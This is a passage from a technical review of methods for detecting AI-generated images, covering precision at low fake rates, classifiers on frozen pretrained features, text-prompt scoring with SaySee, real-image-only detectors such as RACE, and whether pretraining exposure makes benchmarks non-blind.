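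These gains are modest, and the test was favourable. Each stream contained fakes from just one generator. When that generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Wukong, the training set still included the other two, which are close relatives. In a real-world stream where 1% of the images were fake, more than half the batches of 64 would contain no fakes. The method is also "blind" only in a loose sense, because the detector updates itself on images from the test source before it judges them. It therefore needs a steady supply of images, such as uploads to a website, and an examiner with a single image could not use it.

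### How many alarms are correct

Benchmarks usually contain as many fakes as real images, but in most places where people would use a detector, fakes are probably the minority. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends strongly on how common fakes are:

precision = (share of fakes × catch rate) / (share of fakes × catch rate + share of real images × false alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and flags 5% of the real images. It catches 90 fakes and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 real images, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. The next table keeps the catch rate at 90% and gives the precision.

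| Share of images that are fake | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

At CNNSpot's error rates on Chameleon, 86% of its alarms are correct when half the images are fake, but only 6% would be correct if 1% of the images were fake. With 1% fakes, about 3% of the alarms from the average detector in *REALIS* would be correct, based on its results on the Expert set at a threshold of 0.5. LASTED catches few fakes, but it flags fewer than 0.05% of the real images, so at least 71% of its alarms would be correct at that same 1% rate.

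Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference. LASTED's balanced accuracy on the Expert set is about 56%, and a detector with Effort's false alarm rate of 59% would match it by catching 71% of the fakes. F1, which combines precision and catch rate, can even be higher for the worse detector. Effort had the second-highest F1 on the Expert set, 0.68, but a program that flags every image would get 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of real and fake images.

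Average precision also depends on the proportion of fake images, but AUC does not. The 200 images in the earlier example had an AP of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.91. If each real image were replaced by 99 with the same score, the AUC would still be 0.91, but the AP would fall to 0.07. An AP from a half-fake benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a website where fakes are rare.

Kuturin and colleagues came closer to such conditions, with fakes making up about 9% of their images. They also reported the share of fakes that a detector catches when its threshold is strict enough for 95% of its alarms to be correct. For the detector that had learned the file format, this share fell from 100% to 34% when they converted the fake test images to the format of the photographs.

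A user therefore needs the catch rate for each source of fakes and the false alarm rate for each collection of photographs, along with the catch rate at low false alarm rates such as 1% and 0.1%. Measuring low false alarm rates takes many photographs, and supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 with no false alarms.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Thakur and colleagues suggest that news verification may tolerate more false alarms so that fewer fakes escape review, and that a system for attributing art needs very few. Khan and Jion, however, count newsrooms among the users who need extremely low false alarm rates. Both views are reasonable, because an editor can check a flagged picture with little effort, but a newspaper that publicly calls a genuine photograph fake does lasting harm to the photographer.

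## Features from large pretrained models, and whether the test is still blind

A CNN trained on one generator can learn any filter that separates that generator's images from photographs. Some methods prevent this by freezing a large pretrained vision model and training only a small classifier on the model's features for each image.

### Why freezing limits what the detector can learn

A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, plus a constant. The version of CLIP that Ojha and colleagues used produces 768 features per image, so training adjusts only 769 parameters. A ResNet-50 has more than 23 million parameters.

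A CNN trained on ProGAN images can learn to detect a trace that only ProGAN leaves. A model pretrained to match photographs with captions is unlikely to encode such a trace, because the task doesn't require it. A classifier trained on that model's features has to separate real from fake images by other properties, such as texture or shading, which are more likely to distinguish other generators' images too.

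Freezing the features only partly protects against shortcuts, because a classifier will still use one if the features contain it. In the format-swapping test by Xu and colleagues, a linear classifier on a frozen model's features still relied on JPEG compression.

### CLIP with 720,000 training images, or with twenty

Ojha and colleagues also tried a classifier with no weights to train. They stored the CLIP features of Wang and colleagues' 720,000 training images, which were ProGAN fakes and photographs, and gave each test image the label of its nearest neighbour. Distance was one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. If the nearest stored fake is 0.18 away and the nearest photograph 0.21, the image counts as fake.

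With the nine nearest neighbours, this method averaged 84.3% accuracy over 19 test sets, and the linear classifier averaged 81.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on the same images reached 64.7%. On diffusion models and DALL·E Mini, both methods were about 82% to 84% accurate, compared with 53% to 58% for networks trained end to end.

The linear classifier had lower accuracy of the two but higher mean AP, at 93.4 against 90.1. On the street scenes from CRN, its AP was 96.7 but its accuracy was only 59.5%, so it ranked the images well and its threshold was in the wrong place.

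The pretraining data also mattered, as CLIP's features worked better than those of networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Ojha and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's training set covers a much wider range of real images, and because captions make a model represent more of a picture than category names do.

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, asked how few examples are enough. Their procedure has four steps:

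1. Collect N photographs with captions.
2. Give the captions to one image generator, which makes N fakes with matching subjects.
3. Compute the CLIP features of all the images, taken from the next-to-last layer.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes.

The detector was tested on images from 18 generators. With only ten pairs, each a photograph and a Latent Diffusion image, the AUC was above 85 (on a scale of 0 to 100) for both GANs and diffusion models, though clearly lower for commercial tools. It rose by 5 to 10 points as the number of pairs grew to 10,000 and then levelled off. On resized and compressed images, ten pairs were too few, but a hundred were nearly as good as 10,000.

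Accuracy did not always rise with AUC. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, adding training images raised accuracy on Latent Diffusion itself, but for most other generators the best threshold moved away from 0.5 and accuracy fell.

The choice of training images still mattered. Training on COCO photographs and Latent Diffusion images gave a mean AUC of 88.5 over GANs, diffusion models and commercial tools. Training on ProGAN fakes and photographs from LSUN, the collection on which ProGAN was trained, gave a mean of 72.7, and the AUC on commercial tools was 44.7, worse than guessing.

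### The same recipe on newer models

Zhou and colleagues applied the linear classifier to newer models. They trained it for two passes on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of *GenImage*, without blurring or compressing any images. Most of the models they tested are vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images alone.

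The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The *GenImage* column averages only the five generators not closely related to the training source, and the next column averages Chameleon, WildRF, SocialRF and CommunityAI.

| Frozen model | Released | *GenImage*, five dissimilar generators | In the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | 73.8 | 61.7 |
| SigLIP | March 2023 | 79.7 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2 | April 2023 | 79.2 | 63.6 |
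| MetaCLIP | September 2023 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | February 2025 | 91.6 | 82.2 |
| Perception Encoder (PE) | April 2025 | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | July 2025 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| DINOv3 | August 2025 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

Every model from 2025 beats every older one in both columns. DINOv3 averages 96.5% over all eight *GenImage* generators. CNNSpot, trained on the same images, averages 70.6% on those generators and 57.1% in the wild.

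The SocialRF results for several of these models show the same sign of a copying error as the older detectors' results. But Xu and colleagues reran the DINOv3 classifier and measured 93.8% on SocialRF and 91% to 96% on the other three sets, which confirms the 94.0% average.

The DINOv3 model in this test differs from the DINOv2 models in size as well as training data. It has seven billion weights, several times as many as any DINOv2 model.

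Zhou and colleagues then used LoRA to let training change the models slightly. On Chameleon, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 63.5% for PE and from 91.4% to 71.8% for DINOv3. They conclude that training on one generator overwrites general knowledge with narrow traces. Xu and colleagues, using a larger version of PE, found that LoRA and the linear classifier ranked images about equally well, with mean AUCs of 93.3 and 92.9, but that balanced accuracy was 77.2% with LoRA and 86.0% with the linear classifier. At least part of the accuracy loss therefore probably comes from a shifted threshold. LoRA improved the older CLIP in Yan and colleagues' test, so freezing the model is not always better.

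A frozen model doesn't guarantee a good threshold either. PE-SMP, the detector in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, uses features from an intermediate layer of PE. A linear classifier on these features had an AP of 99.0 over seven benchmarks, but it flagged 22.6% of the real images as fake. A linear classifier on features from a smaller DINOv3 than Zhou and colleagues used flagged 67.7% of them, although its AP was still 94.5. Anyone who copies the recipe with another model therefore needs to check its false alarm rate.

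PE-SMP replaces the linear classifier with pairs of reference points. It sorts 4,096 training images into 16 groups by content and gives each group one point for real images and one for fakes. A test image's score depends on which point in each pair it is closer to, averaged over the groups, with the groups most similar to the image counting most. This raised mean accuracy over the seven benchmarks from 88.1% to 97.2%, mostly by lowering the false alarm rate to 3.6%. The same change on CLIP features raised accuracy only from 67.6% to 71.8%, so the better classifier did not make up for weak features. PE-SMP's lead may be somewhat inflated, because its settings were the ones that worked best on Chameleon.

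### Recaptured, reconstructed and edited images

Frozen models lose much of their advantage on heavily processed images. The table shows the percentage of fakes that Zhou and colleagues' classifiers detected in each of the three parts of RRDataset.

| Detector | Original files | Recaptured | Sent through an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 89.5 | 29.8 | 53.2 |
| Linear, PE | 94.9 | 54.8 | 68.5 |
| Linear, DINOv3 | 93.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
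| Linear, MetaCLIP 2 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |

The DINOv3 classifier accepted at least 95% of the real images in all three conditions, so its errors were mostly missed fakes. MetaCLIP 2 caught more of the recaptured fakes but also flagged about 21% of the recaptured real images as fake. The classifiers did far better than CNNSpot, which caught less than 7% of the fakes in either processed set.

They also miss photographs that have merely passed through a generator's encoder and decoder. On three sets of such copies, the DINOv3 classifier detected between 0.4% and 7.9%, while DDA, which was trained on copies of this kind, detected between 68% and 99.7%. Whether this is a weakness depends on the task, since an examiner who wants to know whether the scene is genuine may prefer a detector that accepts a faithful copy.

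Partial edits are a clearer weakness. The DINOv3 classifier caught 45% to 61% of photographs with a repainted region. Zhou and colleagues blame pooling, the step that merges the features of all parts of an image into one list. If pooling is a plain average, an edit covering a tenth of the picture gets only a tenth of the weight in the final features. Effort caught 77% to 80% of the edited photographs, but it also flags many untouched ones, with a 61% false alarm rate on Chameleon.

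### Did the pretraining data contain fakes?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the newer models do better because their pretraining data contained many generated images. They counted addresses from Civitai and Liblib, two sites for sharing generated pictures, in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The number rose quickly from 2023 onwards. A model trained on recent web images has probably processed many fakes, often with captions identifying them as generated.

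Vision-language models provide a second piece of evidence. They place images and text in one space, so that an image lies close to a matching caption. Zhou and colleagues compared fakes with a list of words and phrases and recorded the closest match. For Chameleon's fakes, the closest phrase was "modern design" in CLIP and "AI generated" in MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and PE. For 3,000 pictures taken from a Midjourney forum in late 2025, the closest match in the latter three models was "midjourney_images". Those models must have learned to associate a certain look with the name, though possibly from earlier Midjourney versions.

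SigLIP 2 fits this account poorly. Its closest phrase for Chameleon's fakes was "genuine", which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its training data dating from 2022. Yet a linear classifier on SigLIP 2 features averaged 91.6% on the five dissimilar *GenImage* generators and 82.2% in the wild. If the pretraining data really contained few generated images, a model can support a good detector without having seen many of them.

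On AIGI-Now, a set of images from nine generators released since 2024, a classifier on MetaCLIP features averaged 89.2%, compared with 86.4% for one on DINOv3. MetaCLIP dates from 2023, so its training data cannot have contained images from GPT-4o or Nano Banana. Features learned from older generators' images may have carried over, or the detector may have benefited from something other than exposure to generated images.

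DINOv3 learns without text, so Zhou and colleagues used a different test. They compared it with a version of the same seven-billion-weight design that Meta trained on 493 million satellite pictures, which contain no generated images. The table gives the results in percent.

| Pretraining data | *GenImage* average | Chameleon: real images accepted | Chameleon: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion web images | 96.5 | 93.3 | 89.5 |
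| 493 million satellite images | 70.6 | 94.8 | 12.1 |

Zhou and colleagues call this finding decisive, but the satellite collection lacks faces, kitchens, animals and nearly everything else in the test pictures. A model trained only on satellite images might fail on Chameleon even if the web contained no generated images. The comparison shows that training on web images is necessary, but not that those images must include generated ones.

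A controlled study would pretrain the same model twice on the same web images, removing the generated images for one run and changing nothing else. Zhou and colleagues did not do this because retraining models with billions of weights costs too much. A smaller model would be affordable and could still show the direction of the effect. Removing the generated images is harder because it requires a reliable detector. Researchers could instead start with images collected before 2021 and add a known share of generated ones, say 0%, 1% and 5%. If exposure to generated images is the cause, detection should improve as the share increases, even on generators that supplied none of the added images.

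### Scoring images against two descriptions

If a vision-language model has linked the look of generated images to the words for them, a detector could use the words directly and need no training fakes. Xu and colleagues built such a detector, SaySee, in November 2026. Its starting point is the difference between two text embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes for a text:

w = embedding("an AI-generated image") − embedding("a real image")

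An image's score is the dot product of its embedding with w. In a two-dimensional example, if the first text is at (0.8, 0.6) and the second is at (0.6, 0.8), then w is the first minus the second, or (0.2, −0.2). An image at (0.75, 0.66) scores 0.15 − 0.132 = 0.018, and an image at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04. The first image is more likely to be fake because its score is higher.

With PE, these two phrases alone gave a mean AUC of 95.7 over 24 test sets, better than all eleven trained detectors in the comparison. With CLIP, they gave 55.7, little better than guessing. No classifier was trained, so the ability to tell the classes apart must come from pretraining, which supports the exposure account for vision-language models.

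The direction w also separates other kinds of images from photographs. With MoE-ViE, a second and newer vision-language model, genuine paintings, screenshots and 3D renderings scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations above photographs, presumably because generated images on the web include more artwork. SaySee corrects for this in two ways.

1. It replaces the two phrases with 50 sets of matched descriptions, such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist", and averages the differences. The type of image and its subject then cancel out. The generated side also includes the names of 18 generators.
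2. Text cannot express file format well, so SaySee measures on real images how much each format, image type and subject shifts the score. It estimates from an image's embedding which of these apply and subtracts the expected shift.

With MoE-ViE, the matched descriptions raised the mean AUC from 93.5 to 98.0. The correction from real images added only 0.2 points to that average, but it made the detector much less sensitive to file format.

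The table gives the mean AUC for SaySee and three strong trained detectors. OmniAID, from 2026, was trained on a broad collection of fakes. The other two are linear classifiers that use the same frozen models and image crops as SaySee and were trained on about 320,000 *GenImage* pictures.

| Detector | Standard benchmarks (7) | In the wild (9) | Latest generators (8) | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
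| PROBE | 98.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 90.1 |
| OmniAID | 94.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 | 92.6 |
| Linear, DINOv3 (Zhou and colleagues) | 97.6 | 97.2 | 87.2 | 94.0 |
| Linear, PE | 98.4 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 95.5 |
| SaySee, PE | 99.2 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Linear, MoE-ViE | 99.2 | 98.1 | 93.6 | 96.9 |
| SaySee, MoE-ViE | 99.7 | 98.6 | 96.3 | 98.2 |

SaySee beats the best published detector by 4.2 points, but only about 1.3 of those points come from using text instead of fake training images. The rest come from the newer model and from processing each image as five crops at the original resolution.

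SaySee with MoE-ViE had an AUC of 96.3 on the latest generators, but at a fixed threshold it correctly classified 98.5% of the real images in those eight sets and only 76.5% of the fakes. Xu and colleagues chose that threshold using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, so only the version with a threshold set from real images uses no fakes. SaySee's worst results were on images by GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 that consist mostly of text.

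SaySee's "real" descriptions also include renderings "created by a 3D artist", so it is designed to accept a kitchen rendered in Corona as real. With MoE-ViE, it flagged only 22 of 340 renderings that it had not used for its corrections. An examiner who needs to separate photographs from every kind of virtual image would need another detector for renderings.

### Detectors built only from real images

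Another group of methods uses neither fake training images nor descriptions of fakes, but models real images and flags those that differ. RIGID adds slight noise to an image and measures how much its features change. CLIDE estimates how probable an image's CLIP features are among real images. AEROBLADE reconstructs an image with the encoder and decoder of each of several diffusion models and measures the error, which tends to be smaller for images that came from such a decoder.

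Simple versions of this idea perform poorly. Across Xu and colleagues' 24 test sets, the mean AUC was 56.8 for RIGID, 63.3 for CLIDE and 70.8 for AEROBLADE. Some of CLIDE's reference photographs were also in the test sets, and its mean fell to 61.1 when the researchers removed the overlap.

RACE, the detector in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, does much better by combining three measurements:

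- the average distance from the image to its 16 nearest neighbours among 5,000 real images, using features from CLIP and DINOv2
- the change in the DINOv2 features when the image receives faint noise
- the error of a small network that learned to reconstruct the noise statistics of real images, measured on three small patches

RACE averaged an AUC of 96.6 over six benchmarks, against 95.5 for DDA, the best of the detectors trained on fakes. RACE scored lower than DDA on *GenImage* (93.6 against 99.8), which most of the competing detectors were trained on, but higher on QwenImageBench, a benchmark from 2026 (95.3 against 81.3). Most of RACE's performance comes from the local noise statistics. Without the two measurements on pretrained features, mean AP fell from 95.4 to 89.3, and versions based on CLIP or DINOv2 alone averaged about 60.

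The test photographs came from ImageNet, COCO and LSUN, the same collections that supplied the reference images, which probably inflates every detector's score in the comparison. A linear classifier on CLIP averaged 92.5 in this comparison but only about 55 in Xu and colleagues' tests, although the two versions were also trained on different fakes. When RACE was tested on photographs from Open Images, which it had not used before, its AUC against *GenImage* fakes fell to 90.6. Its threshold was meant to allow 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was 9.1% on Open Images, 7.9% on ImageNet and 2.2% on LSUN.

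### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

You can check whether a test of a CNN trained from random weights is blind by reading the list of its training sets. A detector built on a frozen pretrained model has two training sets, a large one for the model and a small one for the classifier on top of it, and Zhou and colleagues' tests are blind only with respect to the small one. When such a detector recognises a Midjourney image, its classifier was not trained on any Midjourney images, but the pretrained model was probably trained on many.

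The pretraining data may contain the exact test images, other images from the same generator, or only images from older generators, from which the model learned in general how generated pictures look. The first is a real possibility for Chameleon, because part of it comes from Civitai and Liblib, the sites that Zhou and colleagues counted in Common Crawl. A high score is good evidence of how a detector will perform on future generators only if the pretraining data is limited to images from older ones.

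A detector that recognises today's popular generators is useful to a user even if its pretraining data included their images. The problem is using the result to predict how the detector will do on next year's generators. *GenImage*'s fakes come from generators released by 2022, so the benchmark is not a strictly blind test for a model pretrained on web images from 2024.

RACE comes closer to a blind test in the strict sense than the newer detectors do, because its CLIP and DINOv2 models date from 2021 and 2023 and most of the generators on QwenImageBench are much newer. The same reasoning suggests testing any frozen model only on generators released after its developers collected the pretraining data.

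For PE, which appeared in April 2025, Xu and colleagues grouped 67 generators by release date and computed the mean AUC for each period.

| Generators released | Number | Linear, DINOv3 | SaySee, PE | SaySee, MoE-ViE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 18 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| 2023 | 6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 2024 | 11 | 94.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 13 | 93.7 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
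| Second half of 2025 | 14 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| 2026 | 5 | 78.8 | 92.4 | 95.0 |

PE's pretraining data cannot have contained images from the 19 generators in the last two rows. SaySee with PE averaged 94.1 on these generators and 98.7 on the older ones. A detector can therefore work well on generators whose images were not used to train either its classifier or its frozen model. The 18 generator names in SaySee's descriptions don't explain this result, because among generators released since 2024, the 11 unnamed ones had a higher mean AUC than the 32 named ones.

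The drop after April 2025 may be because the newer generators are harder for every detector, or because PE lost the benefit of exposure. The DINOv3 classifier's performance falls much faster, but it was also trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so comparing it with SaySee does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing several frozen models whose pretraining data was collected up to different dates. They would fit the same linear classifier to each model and test all of them on the same generators, with the same prompts and with photographs taken after the last collection date. If newer generators are simply harder to detect, all the models should get worse at the same point in the sequence of generators, whereas if exposure during pretraining matters, each should get worse after its own collection date.

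A model's release date only roughly indicates the date of its newest training image, and the date when MoE-ViE's training images were collected isn't public. Developers could help by publishing it. Where the pretraining images are public, researchers could also search them for near-copies of the test images. Xu and colleagues searched for such copies between SaySee's reference images and their 24 test sets and found no identical pictures.

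A late release date doesn't make something a new kind of generator, either. GPT Image 2 and FLUX.2 follow earlier models from the same companies, and PE's training data may well include images from those models. A strict test would also need more than five generators from 2026, since one unusually easy or difficult generator can move a mean of five by several points.
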